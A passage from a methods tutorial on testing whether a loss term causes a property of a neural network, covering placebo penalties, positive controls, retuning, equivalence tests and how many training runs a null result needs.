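| 25 | 26.7% |

The auxiliary loss appears to help at a coefficient of 2.5 and to do harm at 25, so someone who compared only 0 with 25 would miss the benefit. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.7 to 0.8 points in the conditions that Shitara and Ochiai repeated, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but a sweep of several coefficients at least shows that the effect depends on strength.

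A sweep should continue through zero to negative values where possible. In the two-weight network, the run that starts at $(0.01, 0.03)$ ends with nearly equal weights whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0. But at $\lambda = -0.1$, the imbalance grows as $e^{0.2t}$, and by $t = 36$ one weight is more than one and a half times the other, which shows that the task does not require equal weights. The loss has no minimum at this negative $\lambda$, so the comparison has to use a fixed stopping time.

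The coefficient may also be a poor guide to a term's strength. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text-based environment, with a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. The training method compares several attempts at one task by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. When every attempt fails, the bonus $\lambda s_i$ can be the main difference between them, and then

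$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}.$$

The coefficient cancels. Wang tried 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate fell to 1% or less with all three. The precaution for a reward bonus like this one, as for a loss term, is to record the size of the gradient it actually contributes.

### Throughout training or in a window

To test whether a property can arise without a term, the term has to be absent from the start of training. In the two-weight network, a run that starts at $(2, 0.1)$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ has an imbalance of only 0.07 after 20 units of time. Removing the penalty at that point doesn't change the imbalance, and the weights end at about $(1.02, 0.98)$. A researcher who removed the penalty halfway would see balanced weights and might conclude that balance doesn't depend on it. Fine-tuning a finished network without a term,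 instead of training a new one, carries the same risk.

Changing the loss for only part of training shows when a loss term matters. It can also distinguish the term's effect on forming a property from its effect on maintaining it. Researchers have used this approach to suppress syntactic attention in a language model. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) concluded that weight decay affects early learning and matters little near convergence.

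Later results show that the timing varies with the task. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained small transformers to apply two learned substitutions in sequence, then tested them on pairs of substitutions they had not seen together. Weight decay throughout training gave an accuracy of 0.91. Ali also applied weight decay for only a quarter of training, at four times the strength to keep the total the same. Windows in the middle of training gave 0.74 to 0.93, but the first quarter gave 0.15, which is chance. On a modular arithmetic task, constant weight decay did better than any window.

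Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, found nearly the reverse in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Weight decay during the first 10% of training improved the final loss, while the same amount starting at 60% made it worse. So if applying a term at one stage of training has no effect in one setting, that is weak evidence that it has no effect at that stage in general.

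The effect of a temporary change to training can also reverse after the change ends. In one run with 1.4 billion weights, Arefin and colleagues applied weight decay for the first 44% of training. When the decay ended, the loss was 0.26 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms) higher than without decay. The loss matched that of the run without decay only after 73% of training, and was 0.0275 nats lower at the end. Measuring the loss when the decay ended would have led to the opposite conclusion, so researchers should decide in advance when to measure.

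### Checking that the change worked

A manipulation check tests, separately from the outcome, whether the new loss changed what it was meant to change. It needs a second measure of the property, one that training did not optimise. A lower penalty is not enough, because training minimises the penalty directly and can lower it without removing the property, as happened when adversaries failed to recover information that was still present in a network.

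*Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (Kirti and Zylberberg, 2026) tested two penalties on image classifiers. The noise penalty moves variation unrelated to an image's class out of the directions in activation space that carry class information. The orthogonality penalty makes the directions for different classes perpendicular. On a set of everyday photographs, the orthogonality penalty raised a standard measure of noise separation even more than the noise penalty did, so one could not tell from that measure which penalty had worked as intended.

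They used a more specific test on images of blood cells. They blurred or otherwise corrupted the images, then measured how much of the resulting change in activations lay in the directions that carry class information.

| Penalty, in addition to weight decay | Change lying in class directions | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.0% | 97.8% | 57.9% |
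| Orthogonality | 57.9% | 97.8% | 57.3% |
| Noise | 16.3% | 97.4% | 61.0% |

Only the noise penalty changed this measure much, and none of the networks was trained to optimise it. The table also shows that the penalty's effect depends on the outcome measured. On clean images it brings no gain and perhaps a small loss of 0.4 points, which is about three times the larger standard deviation between seeds. On corrupted images it brings a gain of three points. Each condition had only three seeds.

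The check should also cover quantities the change was not meant to affect, such as the size of the weights, the scale of the activations and the task loss on training data. Measurements like these revealed the off-target effects of the penalty in *Flat oceans*.

### Placebo penalties

Any extra term changes the gradients, and sometimes that alone produces the effect. To control for this, a placebo penalty acts on the same layer with similar strength but omits the component hypothesised to cause the effect. For a penalty on class selectivity, the placebo could use the same formula with the class labels shuffled among the images.

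Wang's experiments show how much a placebo can change the interpretation. Wang used prediction both as a bonus and in an auxiliary loss that trained a 4-billion-weight model to produce the correct description of its next observation. The table gives the success rate near the end of training for one seed.

| Addition to ordinary training | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 49.5% |
| More passes over the same data, no new target | 48.9% |
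| Random noise in the gradient | 43.2% |
| Correct descriptions | 69.3% |
| Correct descriptions, shuffled between situations | 76.0% |
| Random strings in the same format | 73.4% |
| Random words without the format | 61.5% |

Shuffled descriptions and random strings in the same format served as placebos. They did at least as well as correct descriptions, so the gain of 20 points did not come from agents learning to predict their environment correctly. Over three seeds, success averaged 60.9% with correct descriptions, 61.8% with shuffled ones and 70.6% with random strings. Extra computation and noise did not help. The result does not extend fully to a model with 8 billion weights, where correct descriptions may do harm. Two of the three runs trained on them fell to zero success, while the one run with shuffled descriptions reached 78.6%.

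A placebo term should have gradients about as large as the real term's, and an equal coefficient doesn't ensure this. Shitara and Ochiai compared cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, with two alternatives intended to tolerate wrong labels. At a coefficient of 25, the alternatives gave word error rates 2.8 and 3.7 points lower than cross-entropy did. But with 1,296 possible signs, the gradient of cross-entropy at the start of training was about 150 times that of one alternative and 10 times that of the other. When Shitara and Ochiai reduced the coefficient of cross-entropy to match the initial gradients, the differences shrank to 0.9 and 0.4 points, similar to the variation between runs, so most of the apparent benefit came from smaller gradients.

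Matching at the start is not enough for the whole of training. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct sign, the gradient of cross-entropy is $p^{-0.7}$ times that of the weaker alternative. This ratio is about 150 when $p = 1/1296$ but only 1.6 when $p = 0.5$. A better placebo $P$ for a term $R$ has its coefficient recalculated during training:

$$\lambda_P = \lambda_R\,\frac{\|\nabla R\|}{\|\nabla P\|}.$$

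The formula should use the gradients that reach the layer under study. If $\nabla P$ becomes very small, as it can when the placebo's targets are impossible to learn, the formula gives a huge coefficient, and the researcher needs to cap the coefficient or choose a different placebo.

### Positive controls

A null result means little if the experiment could not have detected an effect. A positive control tests for this by making a change already known to affect the outcome, using the same data, measures and number of seeds. If even this change has no visible effect, the experiment is too insensitive to interpret.

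Moon and Brenner (2026), in *Does a Prosody-Trained Representation Help Beyond Trainable Fusion?*, ran an experiment with both a placebo and, in effect, a positive control. They changed an input rather than a loss, but the same logic applies. They kept the weights of HuBERT, a speech model, fixed and added trainable modules that adjusted its activations using a learned 64-number description of prosody (features of the voice such as pitch and loudness). The placebo had identical modules, but these received zeros instead of the prosody description. A baseline had no modules.

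The placebo, in which the modules received zeros instead of prosody input, lowered the word error rate by 0.71 to 1.45 points from the baseline on three collections of spoken English. The experiment could therefore detect differences of that size. Replacing the zeros with real prosody input changed the error rate by only +0.07, −0.09 and 0.00 points. The 95% confidence intervals exclude improvements larger than about 0.3 points.

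The trained network used the prosody input, even though another network did equally well without it. When Moon and Brenner gave the trained network the prosody of a different recording, its error rate rose by 0.42 to 1.06 points. Replacing the input with zeros raised the error rate by 4.85 to 16.93 points, but this is weaker evidence because the network had never received zeros in training. One likely explanation for the equal scores is that HuBERT's own activations already contained much of the same information, so a network could come to rely on the extra input without scoring better.

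### Equal steps or equal training loss

A penalty can slow training, so after the same number of steps the penalised network may differ from the original only because it is at an earlier stage of training. To test this, the researcher can also compare the networks at the same task loss on the training data, excluding the penalty. *NormGuard* (2026), which presents a regulariser for image generators, uses a related control, comparing the regularised model with earlier checkpoints (saved copies) of the unregularised one. The regularised model scored better than all of them, so slower training alone does not explain its advantage.

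Comparing networks at equal training loss can also bias the result. If the penalty raises the lowest task loss a network can reach, the comparison is between a network that has finished learning and one that is still learning. The choice of standard can also reverse a ranking. In models with 405 million weights, Arefin and colleagues compared starting weight decay at the beginning of training with starting it 20% of the way through. The later start was better at the end of training, but the earlier start was better after equal amounts of training without decay. Reporting both comparisons takes little extra work if the researcher saves checkpoints.

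### The retuning dilemma

Hyperparameters are settings that the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate. They are usually tuned for the original loss. Keeping them fixed after a change, as *TRACE* does in its ablation table, can handicap the altered network, but tuning them again can restore what the change removed.

Shitara and Ochiai would have underrated one of their alternative losses if they had not retuned it for a second architecture. They trained networks to recognise single signs with 20% of the labels deliberately wrong. The loss has a setting $q$, and $q = 0.4$ worked well on the first architecture but gave 33.9% accuracy on validation data on the second, compared with 44.1% for cross-entropy. With $q = 0.1$, the loss reached 41.6% on the test data, compared with 35.1% for cross-entropy.

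The opposite danger is that retuning can hide the effect of a change, as the work of Arefin and colleagues shows most clearly. They recorded how large each training step was relative to the weights in runs with and without early weight decay. They then trained new networks without weight decay, keeping overall weight size fixed and imposing the recorded relative step sizes. The step sizes from the run with decay gave a final loss 0.022 to 0.023 nats lower than the others, compared with a gap of 0.017 between the original runs. Step sizes alone could therefore produce the benefit of weight decay. A researcher who removes weight decay and then searches for the best learning rate might find a similar substitute and see no effect of the removal.

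Keeping the other settings fixed tests what the term contributed to one training recipe, while retuning them tests whether networks can do without it. It is best to run both. If a property persists in both cases, the null result is stronger. If it disappears with fixed settings but returns after retuning, that suggests that the retuned settings compensated for the change.

In either case, the researcher should give each condition the same number of tuning trials and choose the settings by task performance on validation data, without looking at the property. Settings that could have the same effect as the removed term, such as the initial scale of the weights, should stay fixed in at least one comparison. Kirti and Zylberberg took an intermediate approach, choosing the best weight decay for the plain network and keeping it while they tuned each new penalty. This shows what a penalty adds to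 a good baseline, but the penalised networks might have done better with a different weight decay.

### Removing terms in combination

Most ablation tables remove one term at a time, which assumes that the effect of each term does not depend on the others. Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *RETRACE*, provide an example where this assumption seems to fail. Their model estimates opioid craving from wristband sensors. It combines a fixed encoder, already trained to recognise stress, with a second encoder that learns about craving. One auxiliary loss, the stress loss, trains the second encoder to predict stress as well. Another, the orthogonality loss, penalises overlap between the two encoders. The accuracies were as follows:

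| | With stress loss | Without stress loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With orthogonality loss | 0.721 | 0.650 |
| Without orthogonality loss | 0.658 | 0.692 |

If the losses had been removed only one at a time, the stress loss would have appeared to add 7.1 points of accuracy and the orthogonality loss 6.3. If those contributions were additive, removing both would have lowered accuracy to 0.587, but it fell only to 0.692, 2.9 points below the full model. Taken at face value, these results mean that each loss lowers accuracy on its own and raises it only when the other is present. This could happen because the stress loss draws the two encoders together while the orthogonality loss pushes them apart, so removing either leaves the other unopposed.

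The usual measure of such an interaction, which *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) applies to the parts of a recommendation system, is

$$M_{11} - M_{10} - M_{01} + M_{00} = 0.721 - 0.658 - 0.650 + 0.692 = 0.105.$$

The first subscript is 1 if the stress loss is present, and the second is 1 if the orthogonality loss is present. A value of zero would mean that the effects of the two losses are additive.

The evidence for this interaction is weak. Xiao and colleagues tested on only ten people, and the 7.1-point difference between their model and a competitor that also scored 0.650 had a p-value of 0.193. A second version of the model, which uses participants' accounts of their memories instead of heart-rate data, shows the same pattern, with an interaction of 0.080, but it was tested on the same ten people. These figures are a good reason to run the combined removal, but they are too noisy to establish how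 the two losses interact.

Terms can also hide each other's effects. If either of two terms is enough to produce a property, removing one at a time changes nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a similar effect from deleting parts of a trained language model, GPT-2 small. Eleven of its attention heads (components that move information between words) help it choose the right name to complete a sentence. Deleting all eleven together lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, while the drops from deleting each one separately added up to only 0.67, because some heads take over when others are missing.

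Testing every combination of $k$ terms takes $2^k$ conditions, each with several seeds. For four components, *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) runs only eight of the sixteen combinations, those with an even number of components switched on. This design separates each component's average effect from interactions between pairs, but it cannot distinguish one pair's interaction from that of the remaining pair. It can therefore show that some terms interact without identifying which ones. If researchers suspect a specific pair, for instance that weight decay and another penalty both produce the property, testing the four combinations of those two terms is a better use of the same computing time.

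### A design sheet

The researcher should fill in the sheet below before the first full training run, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the coefficient, stopping point or measure that gives the clearest result. The entries are for the hypothetical bird classifier, whose loss includes a term $R$ for recognising the background.

| Decision | Entry for the bird classifier |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | $R$ produces the background information in the last hidden layer |
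| Result that would count against it | Without $R$, a new probe's accuracy falls by less than 5 points |
| Change | Remove $R$ from the first step |
| Coefficients | 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times the original, and a weak penalty on background information to extend the range below zero |
| Manipulation check | Size of the gradient from $R$ in the original runs; a second measure of background information, such as how often images with similar activations share a background |
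| Possible off-target effects | Size of the weights, scale of the activations, species loss on training data |
| Placebo | $R$ with shuffled background labels and a matched gradient |
| Positive control | A strong penalty on background information, already known to lower probe accuracy |
| Time of comparison | The final step, and also at equal species loss on training data |
| Retuning | One set of runs with the original settings; another with five learning rates per condition, chosen by species accuracy |
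| Combinations | With and without $R$, each with and without weight decay |
| Runs | Number of seeds per condition, fixed in advance from the variation in pilot runs |
| If nothing changes | Accept the null result only if the positive control worked and the gradient from $R$ was not negligible |

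## How many training runs show that nothing changed

A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. A larger p-value means only that chance could explain the difference. The change may still have had an effect that the experiment was too small or noisy to detect.

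### What a non-significant difference is worth

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) reports a test whose power turned out to be low. The paper's training method searches for images on which a network does badly and trains on those. In one task, networks estimated how a surface was tilted at each point of an image and were scored by the worst error that a search could find. Over five seeds, this error averaged 27 degrees with the new method and 37 to 43 degrees with three alternatives, but none of the three differences was significant (p = 0.056 to 0.15). One of the five networks trained with the new method had an error of 44 degrees, while the others had 19 to 28. With 15 seeds, the new method's average was still 27 degrees, but p was at most 0.002 against every alternative.

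A simulation estimated the test's power by drawing results at random from the original runs, making the alternative's error 1.5 times as large as the new method's, and counting how often the test detected the difference. The power was 0.33 with 5 seeds, 0.69 with 10 and 0.84 with 15.

From these figures we can calculate how much a null result should change someone's mind. Suppose there are only two possibilities, no effect or an effect of this size, and they start out equally likely. If there is no effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate gives a null result 95% of the time. If there is an effect, it gives one with probability 1 − power. By Bayes' rule,

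$$P(\text{no effect} \mid \text{null result}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + (1 - \text{power})}.$$

| Seeds per method | Power | Probability of no effect after a null result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

So a null result from five seeds barely moves the probability from 0.5. If the effect is smaller than 1.5-fold, the power is lower, and a null result moves the probability even less.

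Some experiments have too few runs to give a significant result. Nugent and Deng used the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the runs' ranks. With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the conditions. Even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In *Replication of "null results"*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) reanalysed 15 effects from a large project that had repeated published cancer biology experiments. The original researchers had treated all 15 effects as null. The project counted 11 as successfully replicated because neither the original result nor the repeat was significant. Pawel and colleagues instead checked whether both studies could rule out an effect larger than 0.74 standard deviations, which is a generous limit. Only 4 of the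 15 pairs could. They point out that anyone can pass the project's criterion by making the repeat study small enough.

### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis of no difference. It starts from the assumption that the conditions differ by a meaningful amount, and supports equivalence only if the data rule that out.

1. Before the experiment, fix the equivalence margin δ, the largest difference that will count as no difference.
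2. Train several runs in each condition. Calculate the difference between the two averages, $\hat\Delta$, and its standard error, $SE = \sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations between runs and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of runs.
3. Run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the data rule out a true difference of +δ or more, using $(\hat\Delta - \delta)/SE$. The other tests whether they rule out −δ or less, using $(\hat\Delta + \delta)/SE$.
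4. Accept equivalence only if both tests succeed. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval, $\hat\Delta \pm t \cdot SE$, lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

The multiplier $t$ is 1.645 when there are many runs and larger when there are few. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side, as Patra and Jha (2026) explain in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*. The risk of wrongly accepting equivalence is still 5%, since the true difference can't be above +δ and below −δ at once.

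*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) applies this test to an earlier study by Knopov, which compared two ways of training an image classifier that can also detect unfamiliar kinds of image. The study measured the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives an unfamiliar image a higher score than a familiar one, and averaged it over five collections of unfamiliar images. Two runs of one method gave 0.6998 and 0.7047, and two runs of the other gave 0.7003 and 0.7155.

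The averages differ by 0.0056, which is inside the margin of 0.01. But the 90% interval runs from −0.032 to 0.043, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a difference several times the margin. The study therefore doesn't show that the methods are equivalent or that they differ.

### From a margin to a number of runs

Knopov and Shvai also give a formula for the number of runs. Let τ be the standard deviation between runs, the same in both conditions, so that with $n$ runs each $SE = \tau\sqrt{2/n}$. Write $z_p$ for the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The researcher accepts equivalence if $\hat\Delta$ is within $\delta - z_{1-\alpha}SE$ of zero, where α is the error rate of each one-sided test. If the true difference is zero, this happens with probability π when $\delta/SE = z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2}$. The second subscript is $(1+\pi)/2$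 because the estimate can miss on either side. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{2\tau^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2})^2}{\delta^2}.$$

In Knopov's study, τ was about 0.008. For δ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and 80% power,

$$n \ge \frac{2 \times 0.008^2 \times (1.645 + 1.282)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 10.96,$$

or 11 runs per method. A correction for having to estimate τ from few runs raises this to 12. With the two runs that Knopov had, a simulation accepted equivalence only about 3% of the time. Half the width of the interval is then typically 2.92 × 0.008 = 0.023, more than twice the margin, so the test can succeed only when the runs happen to lie unusually close together. The failure to show equivalence was almost certain before training began.

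Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, and δ = 0.005 would take 45 per method. The formula also assumes that the true difference is zero. If it is 0.0056, 12 runs give only 36% power, and reaching 80% takes about 42.

The same arithmetic works for any outcome if we measure the margin in units of τ. The middle column of the table below gives the smallest margin at which the test could succeed if the observed difference were exactly zero. The last column gives the margin at which the test has 80% power.

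| Runs per condition | Smallest possible margin | Margin for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.74 τ | formula unreliable |
| 5 | 1.18 τ | 2.06 τ |
| 10 | 0.78 τ | 1.37 τ |
| 20 | 0.53 τ | 0.95 τ |

Leavitt and Morcos used 20 seeds in their study of class selectivity, while studies of language models often use three. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends at least five seeds, or three where training takes a lot of compute, along with an equivalence test whose margin is declared in advance. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), which trains every model with three seeds, notes that three can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

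### Checking the formula on real networks

Knopov and Shvai tested the formula on two public collections of trained networks. The CIFAR-10 model zoo contains 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in seed. Their accuracy averages 48.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points. The MultiBERTs are 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from a different seed and then fine-tuned on several tasks. The table gives the number of runs each condition needs for 80% power with a margin of one percentage point.

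| Task | Standard deviation between runs | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (classifying images) | 1.36 points | 33 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.21 points | 3 |
| SST-2 (is a sentence positive or negative?) | 0.49 points | 5 |
| RTE (like MNLI, with far fewer examples) | 6.09 points | 636 |

Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five runs even where the formula gives fewer, because the formula is unreliable below five. A number of runs that is more than enough for one task can be far too few for another, even with the same model and training recipe. On RTE, for example, even a margin of five points takes 27 runs.

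The zoo has enough networks to check these predictions directly. Knopov and Shvai repeatedly drew two separate groups of 33 networks that, by construction, had no true difference between them. The test accepted equivalence in 79.9% of the draws.

The formula did worse when the standard deviation came from a small pilot experiment, as it usually must. With a pilot of five runs per group and a margin of one point, the planned experiments succeeded only 60% of the time, because small samples often underestimate the spread. Replacing the pilot variance with its 80% upper confidence bound raised the success rate to 78%, but it also raised the average number of runs for the whole procedure from 77 to 121. For two groups of five, that bound is about 1.74 times the pilot variance. The pilot runs should stay out of the final test because they determined its size.

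They also compared different training settings, using pairs of runs with the same seed. Differences are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 point? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, two optimisers | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, two activation functions | 10 | 0.12 | −0.56 to 0.81 | Yes |
| MNLI, two learning rates | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes |
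| SST-2, two learning rates | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | No |
| RTE, two learning rates | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | No |
| RTE, shorter or longer pretraining | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | No |

On MNLI, the learning rate has a statistically significant effect, but the effect is small enough for the settings to count as equivalent by this margin. On SST-2, the effect is real and close to the margin. Both RTE results fail the equivalence test, the first because the learning rate makes a large difference and the second because five pairs are too few to draw a useful conclusion about pretraining. With only two of the ten pairs in the CIFAR-10 comparisons, the test would have shown equivalence for 2% to 4% of the possible choices of pairs.

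Using the same seeds in both conditions reduces noise only if a seed that does well in one condition tends to do well in the other. This was true for RTE pretraining, where the correlation was 0.80. The correlations in the CIFAR-10 comparisons were negative (−0.23 and −0.44), but ten pairs are too few to tell whether they are real. If they are, matching seeds would increase the number of runs needed.

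Averages can also hide rare failures. The worst network in the zoo was 8 points below the median. If 5% of runs fail badly, a group of five has a 77% chance of containing no bad failures, and a change in the failure rate would go unnoticed. Researchers should report the result of every run and treat the failure rate as a separate outcome.

### Runs and test items

A measured score varies for two reasons. Networks trained from different seeds differ in quality, with variance $\sigma^2$, and estimating each network's score from a limited number of test items adds variance $v$. If every run has its own test items, then $\tau^2 = \sigma^2 + v$ and the variance of the difference between conditions is $2(\sigma^2 + v)/n$. A larger test set reduces $v$ but not $\sigma^2$. In Knopov's study, $v$ was about 14% of $\tau^2$, so even an infinitely large test set would lower the required number of runs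 only from 11 to 10, before the small-sample correction.

Many papers calculate confidence intervals by resampling the test items while treating the trained networks as fixed. Such intervals show only whether those particular networks differ. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with σ = 0.01, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs.

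*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a language model trained on the answers that most of its own attempts agreed on. The paper divides the number of maths problems that the model lost the ability to solve by the number that it gained. For one run, resampling the problems gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79, which is below 1, so the model seemed to gain more problems than it lost. On a matched set of problems, the ratios for three training seeds were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33. The interval from the single run was about a third as wide as the range across seeds.

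*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise treats the training seed as the unit of replication, although it tests each model on 200 questions. If none of eight runs succeeds, the 95% interval for the success rate extends to 37%, and asking each model more questions would not narrow it. In a study of representations, calculating a property measure from more images or more units in a layer would not narrow it either, because neither adds a training run.

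When a claim is about particular finished models, test items can be the replicates. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 paired trials, the AUROC for telling real changes from sham ones was 0.5007, where chance is 0.5, and an equivalence test put any advantage below 0.0015. The positive control, a model trained to report such changes, scored almost perfectly. This is strong evidence about those eight models, but it doesn't show what a new training run would produce.

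In most experiments, all the runs share one test set and tend to get the same items right, so their scores vary less than they would if each run had its own test set. On SST-2, all 25 models classified 82% of the items correctly, and the textbook formula for item variance gave 3.6 times the variance observed between runs. Adding it to the observed variance would have raised the number of runs required from 5 to 20. With a shared test set, the researcher should use the observed variance between runs as $\tau^2$, and the conclusion applies only to that test set.

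### Margins for measures with no natural unit

Ideally the margin is the smallest difference that would change a decision. Knopov chose 0.01 because a smaller gain would not justify the new method's extra complexity. No such decision depends on a selectivity index or an effective rank, so the margin has to come from the claim under test.

One way to set the margin is to compare it with effects of known size. In the invented bird example, the strong penalty lowered probe accuracy by 31 points. The design sheet's margin is 5 points, so removing the loss term counts as no change if its effect is less than about a sixth of the penalty's. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) used a similar rationale when it tested whether two language-model designs were equivalent to within 0.01 nats of loss. That margin is smaller than the gaps of 0.015 and 0.034 nats between those two designs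 and the others of interest.

The spread between runs should determine how many runs to train, not how large an effect must be to matter. Setting the margin at one standard deviation between runs gives a noisier measure a wider margin, so a large effect on the property could count as no change merely because results vary between runs.

Sometimes the calculation shows that the measure is unsuitable. Effective rank in Sevetlidis's ordinary networks averaged 35.7, with a standard deviation of 18.9 between seeds. A margin of 5 would therefore require about 245 runs per condition, and even a margin of 20 would require 16. Such a wide spread in a quantity that can't be negative also suggests a skewed distribution, which makes the formula less reliable. Taking logarithms may help, and the margin then becomes a ratio, such as a change of no more than 25%.

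Researchers should show how their conclusion depends on the margin, whichever one they choose. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compares how closely language models trained with and without images match human brain activity. It measures the difference between transformed correlations, which has no obvious practical meaning. The margin of ±0.01 was not fixed in advance, but in the whole-brain comparisons the two kinds of model were also equivalent at ±0.005 and ±0.02. Pawel and colleagues recommend plotting the p-value of the equivalence test against a range of margins, so that readers can apply their own.

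### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Here $BF_{01}$ is the probability density of the observed difference if there is no effect, divided by its density if there is an effect. A value of 5 means the data multiply the odds of no effect by 5, and a value near 1 means they barely change those odds. Researchers conventionally call a value above 3 substantial or moderate evidence and one above 10 strong.

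The researcher has to state in advance how large an effect would probably be if it existed. If this prior is a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation ω, the formula that Pawel and colleagues give becomes

$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\omega^2}{SE^2}}\;\exp\!\left[-\frac{\hat\Delta^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{SE^2} - \frac{1}{SE^2 + \omega^2}\right)\right].$$

If 12 runs per method with τ = 0.008 give a difference of 0.001, SE is about 0.0033, and the Bayes factor with ω = 0.01 is 3.1. With ω = 0.002 it is only 1.2, and with ω = 0.05 it is 14.6, because that prior puts most of its weight on much larger differences. The same data therefore give strong evidence or almost none, depending on the prior. For Knopov's two runs per method, ω = 0.01 gives a Bayes factor of 1.4, which correctly reflects how little evidence they provide.

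An equivalence test and a Bayes factor of this kind can disagree because the Bayes factor tests whether the effect is exactly zero and the equivalence test whether it is smaller than δ. For example, the learning rate's effect on MNLI is clearly not zero but is within one point. Changing the loss nearly always changes the network a little, so an effect of exactly zero is implausible from the start in most removal tests, and an equivalence test is usually the better match. Patra and Jha note that a Bayes factor can also compare effects inside the margin with effects outside it, which tests the same claim as an equivalence test but still needs a prior.

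### When only one large run is affordable

A single run per condition can't show how much results vary between runs. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which has one run per condition, treats its comparisons as descriptive for this reason. According to the paper, successive training steps are not independent observations, so thousands of points on a loss curve can't replace additional runs.

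An estimate of the spread between runs from another study can show what difference the comparison could have detected. The small language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute* had a standard deviation of 0.0082 in final loss. If that figure applied to a larger model, one run per condition would give a 90% interval of the observed difference plus or minus 0.019. That interval is too wide to show equivalence within 0.01, even if the two observed losses were identical.

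Repeating only the control condition takes less compute than repeating every condition. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) used the difference between two control seeds to estimate that it could detect effects of about 0.03, and based no claims on smaller ones. This is much better than ignoring the spread between runs, but two runs give a very poor estimate of it. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

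Researchers can also repeat training runs only at a small scale. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* did this because repeating runs at every scale would have taken too much compute. It trained each design with three seeds and ran its equivalence test on those small models. Extending the result to the larger models assumes that neither the effect nor the spread across seeds grows with scale, which the small runs can't confirm.

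A paper with one large run should therefore give the raw difference, say where its estimate of the spread comes from, and state the smallest effect the comparison could have detected. Xu and colleagues reported their results this way when they tested whether self-training made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In three measurements, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. They concluded that any change was smaller than about eleven points, rather than reporting no loss of safety.

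## Penalising a property to see whether performance needs it

Even with many runs, a suppression test can mislead if the penalty fails to suppress the property, if it also affects other things, or if the researcher measures a kind of performance that never depended on the property. Published tests of class selectivity, isotropy in language models and noise in image classifiers illustrate these problems.

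### Class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether image classifiers need units that respond mainly to one class. Their networks are convolutional, so a unit is a feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces as it moves across the image. They averaged each map over its positions, then over all the images in each class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the average for the class that excites the unit most and $\mu_{-max}$ is the average for all the other classes, the selectivity index is

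$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon},$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. If the two averages are 3 and 1, it is 0.5.

The index is differentiable, so it can go straight into the loss:

$$\text{loss} = L - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss and $\mu_{SI}$ is the index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. Averaging within each layer first keeps the deep layers, which have more units, from dominating. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The output layer is exempt because a classifier's outputs have to be selective for classes.

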